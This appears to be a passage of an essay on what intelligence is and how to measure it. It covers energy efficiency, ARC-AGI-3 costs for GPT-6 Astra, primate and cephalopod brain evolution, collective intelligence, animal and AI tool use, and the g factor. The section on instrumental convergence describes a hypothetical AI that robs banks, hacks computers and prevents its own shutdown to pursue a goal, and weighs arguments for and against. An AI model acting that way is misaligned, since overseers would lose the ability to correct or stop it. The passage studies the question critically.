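Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. The formula gives the Landauer limit, which is about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room. One joule could therefore in principle erase about 350 billion billion bits.

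Several researchers have proposed measuring intelligence, or something close to it, per unit of energy. According to *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Takahashi and Hayashi count how much structure a system learns per joule and how much control it gains per joule, while Perrier compares energy use with a score for behaviour. Boris Djordjevic, who wrote that paper, objects that a system can learn a great deal that is of no use to it. He therefore counts only information that helps the system predict or control what matters to its survival or goals:

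Efficiency = gain in useful information ÷ energy lost as heat while learning

He illustrates this with three simple agents. In each round, an agent receives two signals, each 0 or 1, and chooses between two actions. The first signal is like a light showing which of two doors is safe, and the second is like an irrelevant noise. All three agents train for eight rounds. One learns to follow the light, another memorises every combination of light and noise, and the third remembers only the noise.

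| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Heat, in Landauer units | Efficiency | Right answers in training | Success across 1,000 varied environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the light | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 100% | 100% |
| Memorises combinations | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 100% | 54% |
| Remembers the noise | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The first two agents do equally well in training, but the memoriser performs poorly when the environment contains more irrelevant signals. The agent that remembers only the noise uses as little energy as the best agent but has learned nothing useful, so low energy use alone is not evidence of intelligence.

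The example supports Djordjevic's case for counting only useful information. It gives less support to the energy part of the formula, because he assumed the agents' energy use instead of measuring it. He assumed that the memoriser erases three bits per round and the others two, and its lower efficiency follows from that. The values in the last column differ for all three agents and don't depend on energy.

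Djordjevic treats efficiency as only part of intelligence. A trained model that has stopped learning gains no useful information, so its efficiency is zero, but he says its intelligence is not zero. He separately measures how well the model copes with varied environments.

Bennett goes further and includes energy efficiency in intelligence itself, as part of how well a system adapts. But as with Legg and Hutter's small-brained rat, few people would call an AI model more intelligent just because a company had moved it to chips that use half the electricity. Bennett could answer that the model and its chips together can now do more, such as work twice as long on one battery. That is a good answer where energy is scarce, but the improvement is in the range of tasks the system can complete. A test that gives each system a fixed amount of energy would already measure this, without a separate score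 for energy efficiency.

### The price of a game

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy at rest, according to Klotz. It is still cheap to run. ARC Prize estimated what people's brains used while they played its ARC-AGI-3 games, assuming a power of 20 watts and an electricity price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour:

- A 90-minute session uses 0.02 kW × 1.5 hours = 0.03 kWh, which costs 0.6 cents.
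- People attempted about nine games per session, so each game costs about 0.067 cents.

GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000. If that covers the 55 games in the semi-private set, each game cost roughly $340, about half a million times the price of the brain's electricity.

That ratio does not compare energy use, because the price of computing has to cover chips, buildings, staff and perhaps a profit as well as electricity, while the figure for the brain covers electricity alone. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 per session, or about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they finished. This fee is more comparable to the price of computing, because both are what someone charges for getting the games played. On that comparison, the model cost roughly 20 to 30 times as much as a person.

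We would need to know how many joules the data centre used during the run to compare the model's energy use with the person's, but ARC Prize reports only dollars. We would also have to decide whether to include the energy used to train the model and the energy the rest of the person's body uses to keep the brain alive.

With the Standard harness, Astra cost about $50,000 to run without extended reasoning and about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting, where it also scored much better. Reasoning carefully about each move apparently cost less than making many more moves.

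### Would almost any goal lead to seeking energy?

The argument that intelligent systems will seek resources goes back to *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explains it with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and lessons, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could no longer win games, and to make good use of "every joule of energy". Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and expects a system to act on them unless something in its goals opposes them.

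*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized this into a thesis called instrumental convergence. Survival, resources and some other things improve an agent's chances of reaching a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a modest goal could lead an agent to seek resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check its count, if doing so didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

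Simple mathematics gives a reason to expect some such tendency. If an agent gains new options and all its old ones remain just as good, its best option cannot get worse. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that acquiring real resources takes time and may provoke a response from others. Bostrom likewise accepts that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents with poor technology or strong competitors.

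Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people reach their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because it takes a long time and they would probably fail. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources. When Gallow modelled agents with randomly chosen desires, they showed no general bias towards acquiring resources, but they tended to favour acts that left them more choices later. Having energy often keeps choices open, so in practice Gallow and Bostrom may disagree less about energy than about resources in general.

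Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad would find extra money useful, but would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness, the law and other people's welfare also matter. Omohundro could agree, since he recommends giving AI systems goals of this kind. The chess robot is dangerous because its only goal is chess, so the danger from real systems depends largely on whether they will also have only one goal.

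Thorstad also criticises a well-known mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which counts the possible goals that would favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places to stay. If we randomly assign a different reward to each of the three outcomes, the highest reward will be in the room two times out of three. By this count, most goals give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

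Thorstad imagines adding a sealed area called Dreamland, with a great many places where the agent only counts sheep. Counting places in the same way now implies that most agents would go to Dreamland, so we could make them harmless by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting places are all much alike, then the number of places is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

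*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a weaker version of the thesis. It argues that power is useful for most goals, but that it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost total power. This seems the most reasonable reading of the argument, and it means researchers have to test each AI system for energy-seeking.

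### What a definition can include

Even if Omohundro and Bostrom are right, seeking energy results from intelligence combined with a goal and an opportunity. The agent that fetches the milk without stopping for resources has reasoned correctly, but it would count as less intelligent under a definition that required it to seek them. Self-maintenance belongs in a definition of life, and perhaps of autonomy, but it can't be a condition of intelligence, because the mathematician on a ventilator is still intelligent.

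A definition can more reasonably require an intelligent system to work within limited energy, time and memory, as Djordjevic's does, than to acquire its own energy. These limits rule out imaginary agents with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI, but they apply no matter who supplies the energy. For systems that work within the same limits, energy per task is still worth reporting as a separate figure, in joules.

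## Is cooperation a part of intelligence or one of its products?

The mathematician on a ventilator depends on nurses for her care and on other mathematicians for most of what she knows, including the proofs that her most original theorem builds on. Some researchers think intelligence is fundamentally social, either because it evolved for life in groups or because nobody could become very intelligent alone. These are claims about where intelligence comes from, and they could be true even if a completely solitary creature could be intelligent.

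### Did group life give primates large brains?

A mouse lemur's brain weighs less than 2 grams, a chimpanzee's up to 450 and a human's about 1,300 to 1,400. According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains to cope with living in groups. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) describe how a monkey in a large group has to compete for food, form alliances and stay with companions that want to eat or rest at different times.

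In 1992 Robin Dunbar compared 38 primate genera (groups of closely related species). Genera that lived in larger social groups had a larger neocortex, a region involved in memory and learning, relative to the rest of the brain. The share of fruit in their diet made no difference, according to *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*.

The main rival explanation is food. Fruit grows in scattered places, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so living on it may take more memory and planning than living on leaves. Fruit also provides more energy for the brain, which uses a great deal. DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared 144 species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* and found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size. Neither group size nor mating system made a difference.

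Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, showed how such studies can reach opposite results. They tested every combination of six possible explanations of brain size, using data from 40 species. Each explanation appeared in 32 statistical models of the whole brain and 32 of the neocortex. Fruit was a significant predictor of whole-brain size in 26 models, and the number of females in the group in only 4. For the neocortex, the number of females was significant in all 32 models and fruit in none. Shultz and Dunbar found a similar split when they combined 44 published analyses, so part of the dispute is about what to measure.

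In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) used a method that allows for species whose brain size has not yet adapted to a recent change in their way of life. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Group size had almost no effect, and the small effect it had was the opposite of what the social brain hypothesis predicts.

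| Study | Sample | Social life | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar's 1992 study | 38 genera | Larger groups, larger neocortex | No link with the neocortex |
| DeCasien and colleagues | 144 species | No link | Fruit-eaters have larger brains |
| Wartel and colleagues | 40 species | Linked with the neocortex | Linked with the whole brain |
| Grabowski and colleagues | 128 species | Mating system matters, group size barely | Leaf-eaters have smaller brains |

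Dunbar (2026) still defends the hypothesis in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*. He argues that primates form large groups mainly for protection against predators, that large groups favour large brains, and that fruit supplies the necessary energy. Diet would then explain how a species can sustain a large brain, but not why it needs one. This argument would account for both correlations, but it is hard to test with a few dozen species that differ in many other ways.

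Even if group size proved to be the best predictor of brain size, that would not make cooperation part of intelligence. Group life involves cheating rivals as well as helping friends, and a large brain is only an indicator of intelligence. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) tested the animals' abilities directly. Among 96 lemurs from six species, those from species with larger groups did better on a social task but no better on a nonsocial one. Six species is a small sample, but the result suggests that group life improves a particular skill more than intelligence in general. And whatever caused an ability to develop need not be part of it, just as someone who learned French to talk to her in-laws can speak it without them.

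### What people can make only by building on each other's work

Human technology provides a stronger argument for including cooperation. People improve on what earlier people made, and eventually produce things no individual could invent in a lifetime. Researchers call this cumulative culture. *Communication for collaborative computation*, a paper on human evolution, adds that apes often do better than people on some cognitive tasks, but people are much better at learning from others and working out what others are thinking.

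In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) reproduced cumulative culture on a small scale with 300 students. Each student had 45 minutes at a computer to combine six raw materials into tools, cut logs with them, and build a totem pole from the logs. Some worked alone, while others could look up what the rest of their group had made and, in most groups, how. Derex and Boyd also ran simple programs that tried combinations at random.

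| Players | Share that built a totem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 18% | 181 |
| People in groups of three | 70% | 774 |
| People in groups of six | 87% | 1,461 |
| Groups of six who saw the products but not the recipes | 65% | 654 |
| Random programs working alone | 0% | 51 |
| Random programs in groups of six | 0.004% | 99 |

Sharing multiplied the people's average score by eight but only doubled the programs', so shared information helped players who could reason about it much more. Even people working alone did better than the programs in groups.

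The experiment is weaker evidence about cooperation than it looks. The students could not talk to each other, and each was paid for their own result, so they were copying more than cooperating. A group of six also had six times as many working hours as one person, so a lone player given four and a half hours might have done much better.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that general intelligence has collective preconditions, including institutions, economic incentives and the passing on of knowledge. Bakshi draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who regards the "collective brain" of a society, rather than the individual mind, as the unit of adaptive intelligence. Bakshi accepts that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, and so tries to include only what any general intelligence would need, leaving out what humans happen to have.

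Collective knowledge may not pass that test in the form Bakshi needs. A language model acquires a great deal of human culture by training on text, but the people who wrote the text did the cooperating. Like the mathematician, the model depends on a society's past work, but it does not have to be a cooperative member of that society. Cooperation may therefore be necessary to produce the knowledge that a very capable system uses, but that does not mean the system itself must cooperate.

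### Solitary octopuses and cooperative bacteria

Octopuses can solve problems, navigate and use tools, yet most live alone. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago, so their large brains evolved separately from ours. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Species living on or near the sea floor had larger brains for their body size than those in open water. Social species did not have larger brains than solitary ones, either in the full sample or among the 54 species of squid and cuttlefish.

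Basava and colleagues suggest that learning by trial and error is useful on the sea floor because food is more plentiful there and the environment is more complicated. Their data show only a correlation, and much about these animals' social lives is unknown. But the argument against requiring cooperation doesn't depend on why octopus brains grew. If cooperation were a necessary part of intelligence, a solitary octopus could not be intelligent, however many problems it solved.

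Bacteria cooperate without much intelligence. Levin and Resnik mention that bacteria in a biofilm, a layer of cells attached to a surface, use electrical signals to regulate their behaviour. Many bacteria also release a chemical and change what they do once enough of it has built up around them. Because it builds up only when the cells are crowded together, they can act as a group without counting their neighbours.

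### How an ant colony chooses a nest

Rock ants use a similar rule to find a new home when something destroys the old one. They live in narrow cracks, and a colony has to move into one crack together or risk splitting up. It does this in four steps:

1. Scouts go out to search. A scout that finds a crack inspects it, and waits longer before fetching help if the crack is a poor one.
2. The scout returns to the old nest and leads another ant to the crack, slowly enough for the follower to learn the way. The follower makes its own inspection and may start fetching others.
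3. When a scout meets enough nestmates in the new crack, it stops leading ants there one at a time and starts carrying them, which is much faster. The number it needs to meet is called the quorum.
4. Scouts carry over the rest of the colony, including the young.

Suppose each crack starts with one ant. The number of ants doubles every 5 minutes at a good crack but every 15 at a poor one, where the scouts hesitate. After 15 minutes, there are eight ants at the good crack and two at the poor one. If the quorum is eight, the colony starts moving to the good crack, although no ant needs to have seen both. A higher quorum would take longer to reach but reduce the risk that a few mistaken scouts decide for the colony.

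We can reasonably say that the colony makes this choice. Levin and Resnik borrow the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. They count a collection of parts as an agent if the parts work together well enough to pursue a goal on a different scale from their own. The colony meets this condition when it compares nests, but that doesn't imply that it has general intelligence or that each ant understands the choice.

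A crowd can produce a good answer without being an agent in this sense. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes how visitors to a county fair guessed the weight of an ox, and the average of their guesses was within 1% of its true weight. But the visitors were not working together, and the statistician Francis Galton had to collect and combine their guesses afterwards. In the ant colony, the answer comes from the ants' own interactions, which is a good reason to credit it to the colony and not to an outside observer.

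### Do human groups have a general intelligence?

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested whether some groups do well at most tasks, as some people do well on most mental tests. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c* by analogy with *g*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18%.

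Each group then played checkers against a computer. The correlation between a group's *c* and its result was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the members' average intelligence and the result was 0.18, low enough to be chance. A second study, of 152 groups, found a similar factor, but the correlation between *c* and performance on an architectural design task was lower, at 0.28. Groups had a higher *c* when their members were better at reading emotions from people's eyes and when they shared the talking more equally.

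Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups had barely tried. Such groups would do badly at everything, so scores would correlate across tasks even if no general ability existed. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that their critics had misinterpreted the evidence and that the data did not support the low-effort explanation.

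The most worrying evidence came from Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), who found in *g versus c* that every attempt to reproduce the factor by researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors had failed at least partly, while every attempt involving them had succeeded. Across 857 groups, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks. The members' average intelligence correlated with that performance at only 0.06 in the smaller set of studies that measured it, but the correlation averaged 0.28 in three earlier meta-analyses. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

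In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) have since combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They found that a general factor made up of collective memory, attention and reasoning fitted the data best, especially for groups that had worked together for some time. Woolley is a co-author, so the result still needs independent replication. Groups differ in how well they work together, but it is still uncertain whether one general ability explains those differences. Even if it does, *c* only ranks groups against each other, so a high score does not show that a group is more intelligent than its best member.

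### Teams of AI models

A developer can divide a large job among several AI models, with one planning the work and others writing code, searching for information or checking results. Together they may finish a job that none of them could finish alone, for example because the material is too long for any one model to process at once. Some researchers have proposed that AGI could first appear as a network of systems with different skills, none of which is an AGI by itself.

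Some definitions of AGI fit such a network better than others. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" in the plural and does not say whether one of them must be able to do all the work. Goertzel and Pennachin's book requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding, which is harder to attribute to a network if each model has information about its own task but none has the whole plan. By Levin and Resnik's standard, a team that shares a plan and corrects its members' mistakes is more plausibly one agent than a collection of models whose answers a person has to compare and combine.

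A team of good agents can still perform badly, because one member's mistakes can spread to others that would not have made them alone. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, agents picked up an older model's drift, though this happened in a handover between two models, not in a large team.

A fair test of cooperation also has to give the team and the single model the same amount of computing. Suppose six copies of a model together solve 60 of 100 problems, while one copy solves 40. If one copy also solves 60 when it runs six times as long, the team's advantage came from the extra computing, not cooperation.

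## Does using tools show intelligence?

The veined octopus collects discarded coconut shells, carries them around and assembles them into a shelter. The biologists who described this in 2009 called it tool use. Crain, Giray and Abramson (2013) objected in *A Tool for Every Job* that the biologists had not tested the behaviour against the definition of tool use they alluded to.

Tool use is not a reliable sign of intelligence, because researchers disagree about what counts as using a tool, and tool use is not rare among animals without much intelligence. Scientists once thought that only humans used tools, and many still treat tool use as a sign of intelligence.

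### Four definitions and two gulls

The best-known definitions of animal tool use differ in what the animal has to do with the object:

- **Jane van Lawick-Goodall (1970)**, better known as Jane Goodall, required an external object that serves as an extension of the mouth, beak, hand or claw and helps the animal reach an immediate goal.
- **Benjamin Beck (1980)** required an unattached object that changes the form, position or condition of something else, or of the user. The animal must hold or carry the object during use or just before, and must be responsible for positioning it correctly.
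- **St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use***, required control over an object that the animal can move freely. The animal must aim either to change something physically through a dynamic interaction, such as striking or probing, or to affect the flow of information.
- **Robert Shumaker and colleagues (2011)** revised Beck's definition so that the object can be attached to something, provided the animal can manipulate it.

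Crain and colleagues broke down ten published definitions, including these four, into 19 criteria. The most common criterion, the use of an external object, appeared in seven of the ten. They also reviewed 100 publications on tool use and found 18 definitions. Fewer than half of the publications clearly stated which definition they used. In *Impacted Bones*, Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues (2026) note that the definition researchers choose can affect how they interpret a primate's mental and manual abilities.

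Suppose one gull breaks a mussel by dropping a stone on it, and another breaks a mussel by dropping it on a stone. By Beck's definition, only the first gull uses a tool, because it carried the stone that changed the mussel, while the second never held the stone. Yet both gulls have to find something hard, take aim and let go at a good height, so the definition doesn't show that either is more intelligent.

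St. Amant and Horton discuss several cases that test Beck's definition against their own:

| Behaviour | Beck | St. Amant and Horton |
|---|---|---|
| A gull drops a stone on a mussel | Tool use | Tool use |
| A gull drops a mussel on a stone | Not tool use | Not tool use |
| A bird pulls up a string with food tied to it | Not tool use | Not tool use |
| A bird swings a hook on a fixed string to catch a bucket of food | Not tool use | Tool use |
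| A chimpanzee stacks boxes and climbs up to some fruit | Tool use | Not tool use |
| A gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick | Only on a loose reading | Tool use |

They treat a similar pair of cases the same way, though the gulls are not their example. They count a wasp that pounds the ground with a pebble as using a tool, but not a chimpanzee that pounds a nut on the ground, because the nut is what the chimpanzee wants to change. They also exclude the stacked boxes, because the boxes only stay where the chimpanzee put them. Yet stacking boxes surely takes at least as much planning as scratching an itch with a stick, which both definitions count as tool use.

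Some researchers now prefer a narrower category called tooling, in which the animal holds the object while using it to act mechanically on a target. Neither gull would qualify, because both let go of the object. Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, suggest keeping the broad category but dividing it by whether the animal holds or releases the object, and whether the object works by contact or by conveying information. They expect generalizations within these smaller groups to be more reliable.

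None of these definitions requires the animal to understand what it is doing. Beck's book and its later edition were meant to collect every reported case of animal tool use, and *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* notes that they deliberately left out questions about cognition. A category designed this way is unlikely to match intelligence closely.

### Wasps, chimpanzees and crows

Some digger wasps close their burrows by pounding the soil with a pebble. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan thought this was intelligent and that some people might even call it rational. Later researchers classed it as stereotyped tool use, meaning that all members of a species do it in much the same way, in one kind of situation, with little or no learning. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* (Colbourne and Auersperg, 2025) describes one explanation, which is that the wasps' ancestors already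 placed stones on their burrows, so only the change from placing to pounding had to evolve.

Chimpanzee tool use varies far more. Some chimpanzees use a set of tools to open a termite mound and then fish for termites inside. Researchers have estimated that wild chimpanzees use tools in 42 ways, but that any one community uses only 6 to 22 of them. In Côte d'Ivoire, some communities west of the Sassandra River crack nuts with tools, while those to the east do not, even where they have plenty of nuts and stones. This pattern is hard to explain if every chimpanzee inherits the same fixed routine.

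New Caledonian crows complicate this contrast. Young crows raised without a tool-using adult still learn to use simple sticks, so they must inherit some of the behaviour. But some wild crows cut stepped, tapering tools from the barbed leaves of pandanus plants. Captive adults that had never made these tools did not start when researchers gave them the leaves, and young wild crows need a year or more to make them as well as adults do. In experiments, crows have taken account of a tool's length and thickness, used several tools in sequence and kept useful ones for later.

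A captive crow called Betty became famous for bending wire into a hook to reach food. Researchers later found that some wild crows bend the handles of their hooked sticks, so Betty may have relied on an inherited routine. Even so, she used it on an unfamiliar material and for a different purpose.

Colbourne and Auersperg conclude that dividing tool use into stereotyped and flexible kinds has held back research, because inherited behaviour can be flexible. Human hands, for example, seem to have adapted to using stone tools, and babies begin hammering with objects at about six months, yet no other animal uses tools more inventively. Colbourne and Auersperg add that researchers have done little work on the cognition of tool-using insects, and that some insects use objects more flexibly than expected. Wasps may therefore also use tools less rigidly than is commonly thought.

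### What experiments add

Seeing an animal use a tool once does not show what the animal would have done with a different tool or task. Experimenters can find this out by changing one thing at a time.

Witgar Wiegele, a farmer in southern Austria, noticed more than ten years ago that his cow Veronika sometimes picked up sticks and scratched herself with them. This may simply have been a habit of rubbing against whatever was in her mouth. *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*, a statement from Vienna's veterinary university, Vetmeduni, describes how researchers tested her with a broom. They laid it on the ground with the bristles pointing left or right at random, so that a habit of using the nearest end could not explain her choices, and recorded which end she used and where. She preferred the bristles for her back and the handle for softer areas such as her udder.

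Experiments can also reveal abilities that animals rarely use in the wild. Wild gorillas seldom use tools, perhaps because they can get most of their food by strength alone, but in a survey of a dozen zoos, keepers reported that nearly all their gorillas used them. Wild bonobos use far fewer tools than wild chimpanzees, but in zoos and sanctuaries their tool use is about as varied as that of chimpanzees. Researchers who gave the great apes the same tool tasks found surprisingly few differences between species. The number of tools a species uses in the wild is therefore a poor measure of what it can do.

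Tool use can also be a weaker sign of other abilities than we might expect. Some woodpecker finches in the Galápagos use twigs or cactus spines to get at insects, and others don't. Dani and Ramsey describe an experiment in which researchers gave four problems to both groups and to a related species that never uses tools. The researchers expected the tool users to learn faster because the tasks resembled their natural way of feeding. But the tool users did no better on the physical problems, and did better on only one test of general learning.

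Comparisons between species give more support to the idea that tool use is a sign of intelligence. Colbourne and Auersperg cite a study in which primates that used tools more also tended to innovate, learn from one another and deceive one another more. Tool-using birds also have larger brains on average than other birds. Tool use is therefore some evidence of a species' intelligence, but the finches show that it can be very weak evidence of an individual's.

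### The wolf and the crab trap

In 2023 something began damaging the traps that the Haíɫzaqv Nation, on the coast of British Columbia, uses to control an invasion of European green crabs. Some of the damaged traps stayed under water even at low tide, so people suspected seals or otters. Artelle and Paquet (2025) report in *Potential Tool Use by Wolves (Canis lupus)* that cameras installed in May 2024 filmed a wolf the next day, coming out of the water with a trap's buoy in her mouth. In three minutes, she dropped the buoy on the beach, went back for the rope, pulled it in stages until the trap appeared, tore the netting, removed the bait cup and ate the bait.

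Artelle and Paquet call this potential tool use because Shumaker and colleagues don't count rope-pulling. Their definition requires the animal to arrange the tool and food correctly itself, but the wolf found the rope already tied to the trap. Artelle and Paquet suggest that such a sophisticated sequence might deserve an exception, especially since people also retrieve crab traps by pulling the rope.

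The researchers think the wolf probably understood that the buoy led to hidden bait, but they accept that she could have learned by trial and error. Many of the traps lie exposed at low tide, so she may have started with those and gradually moved to deeper ones. In February 2025, the cameras recorded a different wolf pulling the line of a trap that was only partly under water. Researchers could test understanding by laying two ropes on the beach, one visibly cut, and seeing whether a wolf ignored the cut one from the start.

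Calling the wolf's behaviour tool use would not show whether she understood how the rope worked. A wolf that had only learned that pulling ropes brings food would look the same on film as one that understood why, and either could meet a loose definition of tool use.

### Skill without tools

Most definitions of tool use exclude nest-building, however skilful. Dani and Ramsey explain that tool use involves a user, a tool and a separate target, as when a crow uses a twig to extract a grub. A crow that adds a twig to its nest is not using the twig to act on something else. St. Amant and Horton also exclude nest-building, because it only puts objects into a fixed arrangement.

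These definitions of a tool are reasonable, but they don't depend on how difficult the task is. All great apes build a nest every night, sometimes by bending and weaving branches. Mike Hansell and Graeme Ruxton have argued that birds' tool use involves no more complex handling of objects than their nest-building does. Anyone who treats a bird's poking a hole with a twig as evidence of intelligence, but not its weaving a nest, needs a better reason than that only the twig is called a tool.

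Researchers' own interests may explain part of it. Sally Street and co-authors compared publications on tool use and nest-building and found that those on tool use received more citations, appeared in more prominent journals and used more words suggesting intelligence. The same was true of studies of great apes alone, or of crows and their close relatives alone, so the choice of species doesn't explain the difference. This suggests that tool use gets extra credit because it looks human, though it doesn't prove that nest-building takes as much intelligence.

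A paralysed mathematician can prove theorems even though she cannot pick up a stick, so tool use cannot be part of the definition of intelligence. It is still evidence of intelligence, and that evidence is stronger when an animal adapts a tool to a new problem than when it repeats the same action in the same setting.

### What a tool call is

A language model cannot pick up a stick either. It produces text, and the harness around it can use some of that text to operate other software. This is known as a tool call, and it usually works as follows:

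1. The harness gives the model a description of the available tools, such as a calculator, and the format for requesting them.
2. The model writes a request in that format, for example to multiply 4,817 by 936.
3. The harness detects the request, runs the calculator and adds the answer, 4,508,712, to the text the model receives.
4. The model continues from there, and can request another tool if it needs one.

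A model can use the same procedure to search the web, open a file or run a program. Beck's definition does not cover these actions, because the model never holds or carries anything. St. Amant and Horton's definition fits a little better, since a web search brings in information much as the gorilla's stick does. But a search engine is hardly an object that the model moves around.

Burnell and colleagues define tool use more broadly, as the ability to use external objects, systems or resources in pursuit of a goal. But *Robot tool use*, a survey of research on robots, points out that if using any object for a goal counted, a robot would be using a tool whenever it stood on the floor.

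Burnell and colleagues also separate carrying out an action from deciding which action to take. The distinction is useful here because a correctly written request for a calculator is weak evidence of intelligence. A model trained to request one for every sum, even 2 + 2, would be more like the wasp with its pebble. Choosing or making a suitable tool for an unfamiliar problem is better evidence.

### Solvers that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself

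ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra make its own tools when it played the ARC-AGI-3 games in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write programs and run them in a sandbox (an isolated area of a computer). For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, simulate the game and search for good moves.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then another to handle combat and a third to model the patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

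Astra almost certainly learned to write maze-solving programs during training, just as Betty may have inherited a way of bending sticks. But a general maze-solver doesn't include rules for the guards in this game, so Astra had to discover those rules before it could program them. It also checked whether they were right. This is much closer to the flexible tool use of crows and chimpanzees than an ordinary calculator request is.

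ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, partly because the human players could not run code and had no scratch pad. But Astra did not need to run code to play well. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

### Model or system?

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning. With extended reasoning off, it scored 35.2% in the Standard harness. Switching to the Provider Adapter alone raised the score to 96.7%, while turning reasoning up to the maximum in the Standard harness raised it to 62.7%.

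Burnell and colleagues nevertheless favour testing a model together with its tools. They argue that testing the model alone will become increasingly impractical, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. They add that the human brain also has specialised parts, and nobody tests a person's intelligence by trying to remove them.

Letting a model use tools during a test makes its intelligence depend on its harness. Burnell and colleagues admit that it can also make it unclear what the test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, a good score may show only that it is good at searching. They therefore say that people who take the same test for comparison should at least have the same tools.

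Giving people and machines the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much of their ability comes from the tools. Suppose people answer 60 out of 100 history questions correctly from memory and 85 with internet access, while an AI system answers 50 without access and 95 with it. The people do better from memory, but the system does better when both can search. A tester needs all four scores to see this, and can get them only if the system's search tool can be switched off.

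Biologists rarely have trouble telling an animal from its tools, because an animal has a skin. St. Amant and Horton treat the skin as the approximate boundary between the animal and its environment, so a crow's beak is part of the crow but a twig is not. An AI system has no such boundary. A search engine that anyone can use looks like an external tool, whereas a store that saves the model's own unfinished reasoning looks more like part of the system.

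The rule that keeps the wolf's rope from counting as a tool may help divide the credit. Astra wrote its own solvers, so it deserves credit for them, even though someone else supplied the sandbox. The Provider Adapter is harder to judge because engineers designed how it stores reasoning, but Astra produced the reasoning.

Which score to use also depends on the purpose. A company that wants to use Astra needs to know how the model performs with the harness the company will have, while a researcher comparing models from different companies needs to test them under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them separately.

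## Is generality one ability or many?

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how well it learns small games. They are evidence about its other abilities only if abilities tend to be correlated. If one general ability underlies all the others, a few good tests are enough to measure it; otherwise, a tester has to measure many abilities separately and decide how to combine them.

### How psychologists find a general factor

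The general factor, *g*, comes from the tendency of scores on different mental tests to rise and fall together, which psychologists call the positive manifold. They extract *g* roughly as follows:

1. Give a large group of people several different tests.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people.
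4. Calculate what share of all the variation in scores this total accounts for.

The total in the third step is called the first principal component, and it serves as an estimate of *g*. (Some researchers use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside whatever is unique to each test, so shares from different studies are only roughly comparable.) If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, then:

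Share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If five tests all correlate at 0.4, a single total score can capture (1 + 4 × 0.4) ÷ 5 = 52% of the variation in them. Even if the tests are unrelated, the total can capture 20%, because it can always capture at least one test's worth of variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual share for people at 40% to 60%.

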